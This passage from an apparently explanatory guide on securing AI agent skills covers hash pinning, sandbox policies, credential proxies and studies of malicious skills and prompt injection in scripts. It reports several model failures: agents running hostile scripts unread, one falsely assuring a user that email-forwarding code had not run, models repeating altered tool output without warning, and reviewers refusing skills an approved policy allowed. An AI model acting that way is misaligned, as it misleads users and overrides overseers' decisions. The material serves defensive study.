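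7. Keep a way to withdraw a package. The team needs a list of which machines have which skills, with their hashes. When somebody reports a bad version, an administrator blocks its hash, deletes the installed copies and searches for the same files under other names. The seven copies of the malicious setup guide were identical, so one hash would have found all of them. An edited copy has a different hash, so the search should also look for the addresses the malicious version contacts. Deleting a skill does not undo anything it has already done, and cleaning up an affected machine is a separate job.

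### The form-filling skill after approval

Suppose the author of the invented form-filling skill removes the undocumented upload from validate.py, and a team approves the corrected version in March. Its scripts load a PDF library, and SKILL.md links to a help page. Four things then go wrong:

- In April a hijacker takes over the author's account and puts the upload back.
- In May the PDF library has a malicious new release that copies every form it opens to a server.
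- In June a new owner of the help page replaces it with instructions to download a program.
- In July the registry removes the March version, because fill_form.py leaves bank details in a file that every user of the machine can read. The team's reviewers had missed this.

| Measure | April: changed script | May: new library release | June: replaced page | July: withdrawn version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
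| Team's own copy | Keeps it out | No effect | No effect | No effect; the team's copy survives the removal |
| Hashes compared before each run | Stops the run if the changed file has reached the machine | No effect | No effect | No effect; the files match |
| Locked libraries | No effect | Keeps it out | No effect | No effect |
| Nothing fetched during use | No effect | Keeps it out if the team installed the library in advance | Keeps it out | No effect |
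| Differences reviewed at each update | Shows the new upload | Shows a new version in the lock file | No effect | No effect |
| Withdrawal list | Works once someone reports it | Works once someone reports it | Works once someone reports it | Removes the skill |

Comparing file hashes stops only the April change. In May the scripts are exactly the ones the team approved, and the code that does the stealing is in a library outside the skill's folder.

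The July column also shows a drawback of pinning versions. If the author repairs the flaw, machines pinned to the March version keep the flawed script until someone approves the repair. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command skips pinned skills and displays a notice, so a team needs someone to act on those notices.

### What marketplaces and agent products support

Several companies added parts of this procedure to their tools during 2026.

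| Tool | How it fixes contents | How it reports changes or withdraws a skill |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's gh skill | Pins to a release tag or a commit; publishers can choose releases that nobody can alter | Compares a recorded hash of the skill's folder with the repository |
| Skills CLI, the installer for skills.sh | Writes a lock file with one SHA-256 hash per skill | Compares folder hashes when the user asks for a check |
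| Claude Code marketplaces | Owner of the marketplace can name a commit for each plugin | Can mark a plugin as removed; removing a marketplace uninstalls its plugins |
| NVIDIA's signed skills | Signature covers the files in the skill's folder | Verification fails if a file has changed |

When gh skill looks for updates, it compares the hash it recorded at installation with the one in the online repository. This detects changes by the author, but not edits to the script on the user's disk. The command also stores its record in SKILL.md, so the installed file no longer matches the one the reviewer read. A team should calculate its own hashes after installation.

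Skills CLI calculates its project hash from the name and contents of each file, so renaming a file also changes the hash. The hash leaves out any folder called node_modules, where JavaScript programs usually keep their libraries, so a team has to check those separately. In the documented format, a lock-file entry includes the source repository and the hash but no commit. A mismatch shows that a newly downloaded copy differs from the approved one, but the entry alone is not enough to find the approved version.

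Anthropic notes that a version number does not pin a Claude Code plugin if the marketplace builds it by running a command on the user's machine. A reviewer should look for such entries in any marketplace the team uses.

An attacker who can replace both a skill's files and the list of their hashes can make the two match, but cannot produce a valid signature without the signer's private key. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature file that accompanies the skill and covers its whole folder. According to NVIDIA, signing establishes whether "what shipped is what was reviewed", while scanning separately checks whether the content seems safe. The signature does not cover web pages or libraries outside the folder. An old version also keeps its valid signature after someone discovers a flaw in it, so a team still needs a list of withdrawn versions.

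There is little public data on how many people use these features. GitHub released gh skill as a public preview and tells users that it does not verify the skills they install. NVIDIA signs the skills in its own catalogue. Two small independent tools check more. ski verifies each skill against the recorded hash before installing it, and gskill can recalculate the hashes of installed skills and stop an automated build if they differ from the lock file. The skill standard requires none of this, and Li and colleagues found no product setting that ties a user's approval to one version of a skill's contents. A team whose agent product has no such setting can still keep its approved skills in Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, which records a hash for each saved file and can list the files that have changed since.

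## Having the agent read a script before running it

An agent can open a bundled script as easily as it opens SKILL.md. With the form-filling skill, the model would see the upload on line 36 of validate.py and could compare it with the skill's description. It could then refuse to run the script, or explain the line to a user who cannot read code. Reading can also reveal code that runs only under conditions a test run never met.

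Reading a script before running it does catch malicious code in some cases. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) gave agents finance, consulting and legal tasks in simulated offices where an attacker had planted or replaced files. In one task, the user asked Anthropic's Opus 5 to work out a company's cash position with a prepared helper program. Opus 5 read the source first and found no financial calculation, only code that forwarded an email containing a one-time password to an outside address. It did not run the program and advised the user not to run it either.

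In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on whether the model sees it. They installed malicious skills on a live OpenClaw agent and tried to make it do things like email out a passport scan or delete its own workspace. Some skills had the attack in SKILL.md, which the model reads, and others had it in a script. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out without asking for confirmation.

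| Model | Attack in SKILL.md | Attack in a script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.6 stopped almost every attack it could see, but none of those in scripts it ran without reading. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks were different, and spotting harm in code is not the same as spotting it in prose. Still, even a careful model clearly offers much less protection when it doesn't see the code.

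### Whether agents open scripts on their own

No one seems to have published a count of how often agents open a skill's scripts in ordinary work. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that most models ran the scripts without examining them and that GPT-5.4 occasionally read one and refused. GPT-5.4 halted 23 per cent of the script attacks, but it may have read scripts more often than that, because it may have read some and run them anyway.

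The closest thing to a count comes from a different setting. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a one-sentence data-processing task in a folder that held a data file and a planted Python file with the same name as one of Python's standard libraries. Python can look in the working folder first, so a program that imported the library would load the planted file instead. Agents opened the planted file unprompted in 80 of 90 trials, but its code still ran in 59 of those 80.

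An agent can open a file without working out when it will run. The agents explained the name trick in only 29 trials, and in 10 of those the code still ran. They did worst when the planted file replaced a library that another library loads, because their own code never mentioned the replaced library. Only GPT-6 Astra avoided running the code in all six of its trials. The planted code only wrote a marker file, so some agents may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth preventing. Agents are also more likely to look inside a folder with two files than inside a skill that tells them to run a script.

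The Agent Skills guide to scripts advises skill authors to list the available scripts in SKILL.md and then instruct the agent to run them. An agent that follows those instructions gets the information it needs from the help text, without reading the code.

Who recommends the script also matters. In *APEX-Harm*, when a planted text file told the agent to run the attacker's script, the attack succeeded in an average of 29 per cent of runs across twelve models. When the user named the script, not knowing that an attacker controlled it, the average rose to between 73 and 84 per cent, depending on the variant. The success rate against GPT-6 Astra rose from 0 per cent to between 80 and 100 per cent. A skill falls between these two cases because the user chose to install it but a stranger wrote the instruction to run the script.

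### Instructions hidden in the code

Reading a script can expose the model to an attacker's instructions. Python ignores comments when it runs a script, but when the model opens the file, the comments enter its context window, including any instructions to skip a check or send a file somewhere. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) lists comments and text strings in helper scripts among the places where attackers put instructions for the model.

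It is uncertain how often a model would obey such a comment. The closest test is *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), which added hostile steps to the files of 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, making 202 combinations. In 76 of these, the step was harmful in any setting, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password to an attacker. In the other 126, whether the step was harmful depended on context. For example, an instruction to back up every presentation to an outside server would be fine in a company that runs the server.

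The researchers ran the combinations in isolated containers with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A separate model then checked the command history to see whether the agent had carried out the planted step. For the context-dependent steps, they also tried adding a company policy to the agent's standing instructions, either forbidding the action or approving it.

In a separate test, models received a skill's files, including any scripts, and had to answer yes or no on whether to use the skill. The last column of the table gives the share of tampered skills that each model recommended.

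| Model | Carried out plainly harmful steps | Carried out context-dependent steps | The same, with a policy against them | Recommended a tampered skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68% | 58% | 45% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 43% | 60% | 26% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 46% | 42% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 27% | 7% | 4% |

(The paper's running text gives higher figures for some of these. The ones here come from its results tables.)

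All five models did better when reviewing skills than when using them to finish a task. GPT-5.2-Codex recommended 7 per cent of the tampered skills as a reviewer, but carried out 43 to 60 per cent of the planted steps when it had a task to finish. The two tests may have used different mixes of attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. As reviewers, the models recommended 91 to 99 per cent of the untouched skills, so they were not refusing everything.

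However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of the skills even when the company policy approved the planted step. In one case, Opus 4.5 described the policy itself as an attempted attack. An organisation that used either model to approve skills would have to overrule it by hand to use skills that its policy allowed.

*SKILL-INJECT* also compared planted text with planted scripts. Context-dependent attacks succeeded 72 per cent of the time through a script and 54 per cent through text. Plainly harmful attacks succeeded 63 per cent of the time through a script and 54 per cent through text. Schmotz and colleagues attribute many of the extra successes to models that did not check the script before running it.

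These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and some later ones resist planted text much better. In *APEX-Harm*, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra followed none of 30 prompts planted in documents and messages, and Opus 5 followed two. Others still followed them often, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at 50 per cent and GLM 5.3 Flash at 67 per cent. The safety of having an agent read a hostile script therefore depends a good deal on its model.

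### How well models judge what they read

As a simple comparison, Ji and colleagues, who built SkillDetonate, gave each skill in their tests to an ordinary coding agent running a DeepSeek model and asked whether the skill was malicious.

| Skills | Share the agent called malicious |
|---|---|
| Real malicious skills, unmodified | 84.1% |
| Benchmark attacks, unmodified | 55.3% |
| Harmless skills, unmodified | 0% |
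| Harmless skills, repackaged | 38% |

The agent probably did better on the real skills because so many of them use the crude fake-prerequisite trick, while the benchmark's attacks are hidden inside plausible steps. The agent raised no false alarms on 50 skills, but that result is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The repackaged skills had encoded contents that a small program decoded at run time. Calling these skills malicious was wrong but not unreasonable, because encoded contents can't be reviewed until they are decoded. An agent would have had a better option if it could answer "I cannot read this."

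Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a structured review of another skill, in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. The agent could read and search files but could not use the web or run code. With the Qwen3.6 model, skill-vetter missed 7.0 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones, the best overall score of the six detectors in the study.

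Yang, Ying and colleagues also reviewed the detectors' mistakes by hand. False alarms often came from a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, that the skill needed for its stated job. Some detectors also treated careless flaws, missing documentation or files they could not fully inspect as evidence of malice. The misses are more worrying, because in some of them the language model had found the hostile behaviour but dismissed it as harmless or out of scope. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé found the same problem in their own detector, where most misses were passages that the judging model had examined and judged safe.

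Better instructions can reduce some of these mistakes. When Yang, Ying and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address them, its average score rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 points.

The human labels behind such scores are also uncertain. Yang, Ying and colleagues re-read the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. They classed 34 as harmless and the rest as risky or unclear, so a model marked wrong for clearing one of those 34 might be right.

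### What reading costs

Reading scripts uses more tokens the longer the scripts are and the longer they stay in the context window. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, in which the median skill with scripts has four script files. If a skill has four scripts of 200 lines each, at ten tokens a line, reading them all takes 8,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 for a SKILL.md at the recommended limit.

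An agent normally sends its whole context to the model again at every step, so a script it has read is billed again each time. The table assumes 20 further steps after the agent reads the script and a price of $5 per million input tokens. It counts only the tokens added by reading.

| Arrangement | One session | Fifty sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Run all four unread | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reads one script each session | 40,000 tokens ($0.20) | 2 million ($10) |
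| Agent reads all four each session | 160,000 tokens ($0.80) | 8 million ($40) |
| Separate model reads the package once and returns a 300-token report | 19,000 tokens ($0.10) | 19,000 ($0.10) |

In the last row, the separate model reads 13,000 tokens, and its report then stays in the agent's context for 20 steps. Later sessions can skip both if the files haven't changed. Many providers also charge less for repeated text. If repeated text were billed at a tenth of the usual price, reading all four scripts in the session would cost about 12 cents.

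These costs are small for a single user but grow with the size of the package. The longest skill in *SKILL-INJECT*, for editing presentations, has 253,002 characters, or roughly 63,000 tokens at four characters per token. Keeping it in the context window for 20 steps would cost about $6 a session and leave less room for the task. Reading scripts gives up the token savings that led designers to bundle them, but keeps the consistency, since the agent still runs the same fixed program.

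Hardly anyone will have the agent read the libraries too, because a PDF library of 30,000 lines would add 300,000 tokens at the same rate, far more than the scripts that use it. The model would normally see only the line in validate.py that loads the library, so the library's version still needs to be locked.

Having the model read only part of a file takes less computation. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used pattern rules to pick out suspicious passages and sent the model only those, which cut its input by 77 per cent. It missed 23 per cent of the malicious files. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé used a small model to choose the passages and cut the larger model's input to a little over a third, while catching about as many attacks as a full reading. Both tools look mainly for hostile instructions, so these savings may not carry over to program code, where a harmless-looking line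 can matter because of another line far away.

### Ways to arrange the reading

| Arrangement | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads each script on first use and after any change | One person with a few short skills | Hostile text reaches an agent that can act on it |
| Separate model without tools reads and reports | Teams, long packages, unfamiliar authors | The report can be wrong |
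| Agent reads only scripts that touch secrets or the network | Large collections that people have already reviewed | Someone has to identify those scripts correctly |
| Nobody reads, and the script runs under strict isolation | Compiled programs and packages too large to read | Wrong results still get through |

For the first arrangement, a changed file hash can trigger the new reading. The agent should not decide whether a reading is due. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried a defensive skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before acting, but installing it alone had little effect because the agent did not open it unprompted. The rule that requires a reading has to load at the start of every session or, better, be built into the controlling program.

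The controlling program can also require the agent to read a script before running it. In one *APEX-Harm* run, Opus 5 issued commands to run and inspect a compiled helper in the same step, and its warning came after the helper had downloaded and run a remote script. In another, Sonnet 5 ran a helper, read its source fifteen messages later, and then assured the user that it had not run the email-forwarding code, although the email had already been sent. GPT-6 Astra tried to open a compiled program as text, got an error, and then ran the program. The controlling program should block the run when the agent can't read the file, just as it does when the agent reads the file and finds a problem.

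A separate reader limits the damage that hostile comments can do. The controlling program gives it the skill's description and every file in the folder as plain text, but no command line, network access or passwords. If a comment compromises the reader, the worst result is a false report. The report needs a fixed form because free text from a compromised reader would go straight into the working agent's context. It can use the four entries from the manual review, plus a fifth for anything the reader could not read.

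For validate.py, the report would list the upload, and the controlling program can prompt the user to decide whether the description covers it. Separating the listing from the judging also guards against the model finding a hostile step and then explaining it away, since the upload appears in the report regardless of the model's judgment.

Having the agent read only the scripts that touch secrets or the network saves the most effort, but it relies on an earlier search, which can miss some network addresses. The agent would also skip a clean-up script that deletes the wrong folder, so it should read scripts that delete or overwrite files too.

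An agent can reasonably run a script without reading it if the environment is restricted enough. Li and colleagues note that a malicious script can reach far less under file and network isolation than with the user's own permissions. Compiled programs often have to be run unread. In *APEX-Harm*, when the user passed on an attacker's general-purpose script, Kimi K3 fell for it in 40 per cent of runs when it was readable Python, and in 80 and 100 per cent for its two compiled forms. There were only five runs of each, but readable source gave the lowest rate for every model tested.

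### One reviewer among others

In the example registry of 100,000 skills, 1 in 625 is malicious. If a reading with skill-vetter's error rates finds nothing wrong with a skill, the chance that the skill is malicious falls to about 1 in 8,400. Like the scanner figures, this estimate assumes that attackers don't adapt.

A second reading by the same model adds less than it seems to, because two copies given the same files and the same question will tend to miss the same malicious skills. Two readers that each miss 7 per cent would together miss about 0.5 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but for two copies of the same model the combined figure could stay close to 7 per cent. The same applies when an agent re-reads a package that a registry's language-model scanner has passed. Checking a network record or having a person read the files is likely to catch more of what the first reader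 missed, because the record provides different evidence and a person reads with different habits.

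## Limiting what an unread script can do

Reviews, scans, test runs and readings by a model all depend on someone recognising bad code, but an operating system can limit a program even when nobody has. In a sandbox, it checks each request to open a file or a connection and refuses any that isn't on a fixed list. An upload to an unlisted address then fails whether the code for it is on line 36 of validate.py, inside a PDF library or in a program the script has just downloaded. The limits also apply to code that runs only when a hidden condition is met.

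### What an approval prompt shows

Many agents ask the user before they run a command. For the invented form-filling skill, the prompt would show something like "python validate.py completed.pdf", which gives the script's name and the file it will work on but not the script's code. If a hijacker added an upload to validate.py, the prompt would look the same, so even a careful user could not detect the change by reading it.

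A skill's author can remove even this prompt. In Claude Code, the allowed-tools field in SKILL.md can name the skill's own script, which then runs without a prompt. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* gives the example of a chart-drawing script. The permission ends with the user's next message but returns whenever the skill starts again. It applies even to unattended runs in folders the user has never marked as trusted.

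Cherny (2025), a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, showed in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* that a single approval can be enough for a skill to download and run ransomware. Cherny added a helper function called post_save to Anthropic's open-source GIF Creator skill, which makes animated images. The function looked like a finishing step for the image, but it downloaded an outside script, ran it and hid any errors. In a test environment, the download delivered the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the files without prompting for further approval.

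According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude reviewed the visible code before running it, but that code did not contain the ransomware. A stricter reviewer could still have objected to the helper that downloaded and ran a program, because a skill that makes GIFs has no reason to do that.

Anthropic replied to Cherny that skills are meant to execute code, that users see a warning first, and that users are responsible for using only trusted skills. Cherny agreed that skills have to run code, but objected that a single approval then covers file access, downloads and outgoing connections without further prompts. She called this a consent gap, a term Li and colleagues also use.

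Li and colleagues write the gap as A − D, all the actions open to the agent (A) minus those the skill declares (D). For the doctored GIF skill, D was making an animated image, while A included downloading programs and overwriting the user's files. A sandbox makes A smaller, whereas asking the user to approve a command changes neither set. Without network access, the script could not have downloaded the ransomware. If the author had bundled the ransomware with the skill instead, a script that could write to only one folder could have encrypted only that folder.

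### Where scripts run, and with what rights

The same skill can run with very different rights depending on the product. Anthropic alone offers several arrangements.

| Where the script runs | Files | Network | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted container, through the Claude API | Those in the container | None, and no installing of packages | Nothing |
| claude.ai | Those in a hosted virtual machine | Full, partial or none | Check the account's settings |
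| Claude Code as installed | Everything the user can reach | The same as any other program | Nothing |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Reads nearly the whole computer, writes to the working folder and a temporary folder | Each new address needs approval | Turn the sandbox on |
| Cloudflare's script runner | Reads the agent's workspace, cannot change it | None | Turn on script execution, then any wider access |

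Cloudflare's runner, which it describes as experimental, lets developers add skills to agents they build on its platform. By default, it stops a script after 30 seconds. The container that OpenClaw offers as a sandbox starts without a network. In Claude Code, an empty allowedDomains list means that no address has approval yet. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a list with the same name, but in Snowflake's agent an empty list allows every address. An administrator who copied the empty list from Claude Code to Snowflake's agent would therefore open the network completely.

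OpenAI's Codex has a workspace-write mode that also relies on isolation by the operating system. Defaults change between versions, so the surest way to find out what Codex, Gemini CLI or any other agent permits is to have it try to create a file in the home folder and fetch a page from an unfamiliar address. Anthropic recommends a similar test for Claude Code. The agent has to run the commands itself, because commands a user types directly in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

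Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start. It is off by default. If it cannot start, because a Linux component is missing or the machine runs Windows directly, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has turned on the failIfUnavailable setting. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to run it again outside, and this second attempt needs no new approval if a rule already allows the command. Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false prevents these retries. Hooks and local tool servers, which can come with a skill, run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

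The default read access is a larger problem for unread scripts because it includes files that hold passwords and keys. A script that reads one still needs a way to send it out, so Anthropic says file limits and network limits have to go together. A script with free write access can also get around a network limit by planting code that runs later with more rights.

The setup script of project-init, one of the real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, added a hook to the agent's settings file. Every later session then downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. Two other skills in the collection used a helper script to rewrite the agent's own prompt. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings, hooks and skills folders, and users can lift that block only by turning off file isolation altogether. A policy for another product may have to exclude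 the agent's configuration explicitly. In any product, the policy should also keep scripts away from standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads in every session.

For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends enclosing the whole agent, including its hooks and tool servers. A container or a virtual machine can do this, and a virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it has its own operating-system kernel. Neither protects anything the user shares with it, so a script can still alter the project if the project folder is writable from inside.

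### Permissions that an author declares

A sandbox would be easier to configure if every skill came with a list of what it needs. The allowed-tools field resembles such a list, but the skill format does not require products to enforce it. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field. They also report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, does not read it, but that is out of date. Anthropic once told developers that the field had no effect in the SDK and now says it works there too.

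The change has limited security value because both products use the field only to skip approval prompts. Claude Code has a separate field, disallowed-tools, that removes tools while the skill is active. This does little to restrict a bundled script, because the agent needs only the command line to start it, and the script can then read files and open connections without the agent's other tools.

An author's restriction on a skill can also stop working when the skill is moved to another product. *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a guide to the header fields in SKILL.md, lists several fields that work in one product and have no effect in others, often without a warning. For example, an author can mark a skill so that only the user can start it in Claude Code, but another agent may still start it unprompted. Li and colleagues argue that a restriction that only some products enforce is worse than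 none because it gives users false confidence.

The existing fields also lack the detail needed to configure a sandbox. Permission to use a reading tool doesn't specify which files it may read, and the format has no field for network addresses or secrets. *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, published by grith, a company that sells a sandbox for coding agents, proposes a fuller declaration that would list folders, programs, addresses and secrets by name. The skill would only request access to these. The user's product would grant no more than its owner allows, and any action not on the list would fail.

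ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran in 2023 and 2024, came closer to this. A plugin could perform only the operations listed in a file that OpenAI had reviewed, and its code ran on the provider's server. Li and colleagues attribute the plugins' low adoption partly to the amount of programming needed to write them. Skill authors may well resist a strict declaration for the same reason.

An auditor's job is harder when a skill doesn't declare what access it needs. Suppose a sandbox lets a skill connect to one outside server. If the skill had declared that it needs no network, the auditor would see at once that the sandbox is too loose. Without a declaration, the auditor has to use the description, the code or a test run to work out whether the skill needs the connection.

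Li and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that this leaves every isolation decision unverifiable. An auditor can still check the worst case, since a script with no network and access to a single form cannot leak the user's passwords, whatever its author intended. But the auditor cannot tell whether the script needs a permission that the sandbox grants. A team can solve this by writing the declaration itself from its review notes, which already list every file, address and secret that the code uses.

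### A policy for the form-filling scripts

The form-filling skill's description is enough to write a policy without opening either script.

| Resource | What the scripts may use |
|---|---|
| Files to read | One folder, holding the blank form and the answers |
| Files to write | One output folder, empty at the start |
| Network | None |
| Secrets | No passwords or keys in the environment variables |
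| Time | 30 seconds |

The scripts also need access to their own code, Python and the PDF library, all of which the team makes read-only. The scripts run without network access, so the team installs the locked version of the library beforehand.

In Claude Code, the user starts the session in a project folder that contains an input folder and an output folder. Sandboxed commands can write anywhere in the project, so the input folder needs a denyWrite entry. A denyRead entry for the home directory, with an exception for the project, hides the user's other files. The skill must then be in the project's skills folder, because the denyRead rule would hide a copy in the home directory.

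The list of allowed addresses starts empty and can stay that way. The user should turn on strictAllowlist, which makes Claude Code refuse a new address instead of asking about it. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets, so the team either names each variable to remove or turns on a setting that strips credentials from every program Claude Code starts. The sandbox limits files and connections but not running time, so a small wrapper program has to enforce the time limit.

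Under this policy, the upload on line 36 of validate.py fails and the completed form stays on the machine. The script could hide the failure, as Cherny's helper did, and still print "Validation passed". But when the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code adds the refused host's name to the command's result, so the agent and anyone reading the transcript can see the attempt.

The math-calculator skill, with its hidden connection to an attacker, could run under an even tighter policy, because arithmetic needs none of the user's files. A command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program on the same machine that passes on connections to allowed addresses. A reverse shell normally ignores the proxy and opens its own connection. On Linux that connection would fail because the sandbox's private network has no route out, and on macOS the operating system would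 refuse it. It would fail even if the attacker's address were on the allowed list. A version written to use the proxy would reach it, but the proxy would refuse the connection because the address is not on the list. The agent would still receive 391, unless the script crashed when the connection failed.

The strictAllowlist setting matters most in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In this mode, Claude names the addresses a command needs. If the proxy refuses a connection, Claude can add the missing address and run the command again if the reviewing model approves. Because Claude has not read the script, it has little basis for deciding whether a calculator should contact that address. With strictAllowlist on, Claude Code refuses these additions.

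The script can still do some harm under the policy. It can fill in the form wrongly, or leave a program in the output folder for someone to open later. It can also print the contents of the form together with an instruction to send them somewhere. The agent would read that instruction and could follow it using its web-fetching tool, which is outside the sandbox and follows separate rules, so the user should block that tool in the same session. The 30-second time limit mainly helps against faulty scripts that never finish, since copying a file takes much less time than that.

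These settings apply to a whole session, not to a single skill. If the user adds a skill that needs an online service, the service's address goes on the list and the form-filling scripts can reach it too. Keeping the two skills in separate projects with separate settings avoids this. Sandboxes outside the agent can have the same weakness. grith, for example, acknowledges that its product cannot tell which skill caused an action.

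### Scripts that need a secret and the network

Suppose a skill sends invoices through an online accounting service. Its script needs the invoice, an API key and a connection to the service, so the policy above would stop it from working. A hostile version of the script with access to all three can misuse them, and no general rule distinguishes that misuse from legitimate use. The team can still reduce the damage in three ways.

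An exact address list keeps the script from sending the key to a server of the attacker's choosing. It should name only the accounting service. Anthropic warns that allowing a large site such as github.com can give a script a way to send data out, and an attacker can have an account there too. Even with an exact list, a program may be able to use an allowed name to reach a different host, because by default the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic.

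A narrow credential limits what its holder can do. If the accounting service can issue a key that only creates invoices, in one account, for one day, a thief gains much less from stealing it than from stealing the owner's main key. This works only if the service offers such keys. Even when it does, many people use a broad key because it is the first they find.

The third measure is to hide the real key from the script. Claude Code can mask a credential by giving the script a placeholder. The script sends the placeholder in its request to the service, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request. If the script prints or uploads the credential it was given, it reveals only the placeholder. To make the replacement, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a feature Anthropic labels experimental. The user should also list which hosts may receive the real key, because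 otherwise the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed address. Anthropic's cloud sessions use a similar arrangement for GitHub, with a proxy that holds the user's access token outside the sandbox.

| What a hostile script tries | Exact address list | Narrow key | Proxy holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the key to the attacker's server | Blocked in most cases | Works, but the key can do little | Only the placeholder leaves |
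| Read all the customer records | No effect | Blocked | No effect |
| Create a false invoice | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Copy the invoice to the attacker's own account at the same service | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A false invoice gets through because it is the same kind of request as a real one. The request in the last row gets through because a script can carry the attacker's own key to the accounting service, and the proxy forwards the request because the address is allowed. A proxy that examined each request could refuse any key but the user's. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not filter contents this way, but a team can replace it with one that does.

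Where possible, it is safer not to let the unread script send anything itself. The script writes the invoice to a file under the same policy as the form-filling skill, with no key and no network access. The user checks the file before a short program written by the team sends it, so a false invoice goes out only if the user misses it. Cloudflare's runner allows a similar arrangement, because a script there can call only the tools that the developer gives it, and the developer's own code can make the connection and keep the key. Checking each message does not suit a script that exchanges hundreds of them with a service, because nobody will check them all. The damage such a script can do depends on how narrow the key's permissions are.

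## Checking results and finding out afterwards what a script did

A sandbox can stop validate.py from uploading a form, but it can't make the script check the form properly. Even an honest author's script can print "Validation passed" for a form with empty fields, and the agent will normally tell the user that the form is ready.

### How often agents pass on wrong output

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then altered the numbers the tool printed before the agent saw them. When the altered number was between half and double the true one (sometimes with the wrong sign), 14 models gave it as their answer 35.5 per cent of the time on average. With larger errors, the average was 24.5 per cent. Even on problems a model had already solved without the tool, it gave the altered number a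 third of the time. Rates ranged from 4.9 per cent for Muse Glimmer to 60.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano.

The models often noticed the problem and gave the wrong number anyway. In runs where two Qwen models with fully visible reasoning gave the altered number, they had mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 per cent of the time and written down the right number 64 to 73 per cent of the time. Across this test and a similar one with web search, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated altered content included a warning to the user.

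Agents notice a failed tool call much more often when the tool reports an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models, none newer than Claude Haiku 4.5, through multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the 58.8 per cent probably didn't come from noticing the wrong value. A script's mistake is therefore harder for an agent to catch when the script prints a reassuring message.

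Telling the agent to be careful has had mixed results. In Kraishan's trials, adding a line to the prompt asking it to check each result made no difference. In a test by Yang, Song and colleagues, a similar instruction cut the acceptance rate for wrong numbers from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent.

### Testing the output

The simplest test uses inputs for which the tester knows the right answers. For validate.py, the tester makes up a complete form and a copy with the signature left blank. The script should pass the first and report the signature field as blank in the second. Invented details are better than real ones because the script is still unproven.

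Most of the test forms should be broken, because a validator that does nothing will accept every complete form. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) calls this a vacuous pass, in which a checker reports success without checking what it was meant to check. A report of no errors is evidence only after the tester has seen the checker find an error. Useful broken forms include one with a gap on the last page, one with a single space typed into a required field, and a damaged file. Some complete forms are still necessary, because a script that rejects everything would correctly reject all the broken ones.

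A script can also produce the right result for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a software fix that was supposed to make a "flush" command push waiting output through at once. The agent's patch instead pushed output through on every write, and the flush command still did nothing. The official test passed because it checked only that a push had happened at some point. When testing a script that checks forms, a tester should therefore count a rejected form as a success only if the script correctly identifies the missing field.

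Gao also records a check as "unknown" if it never reached the thing it was meant to test. In one case an agent's edit broke the testing program's start-up, so none of the four checks ran. The result is also unknown if validate.py crashes before it opens the form, so a wrapper program that sorts results into pass and fail needs a third category.

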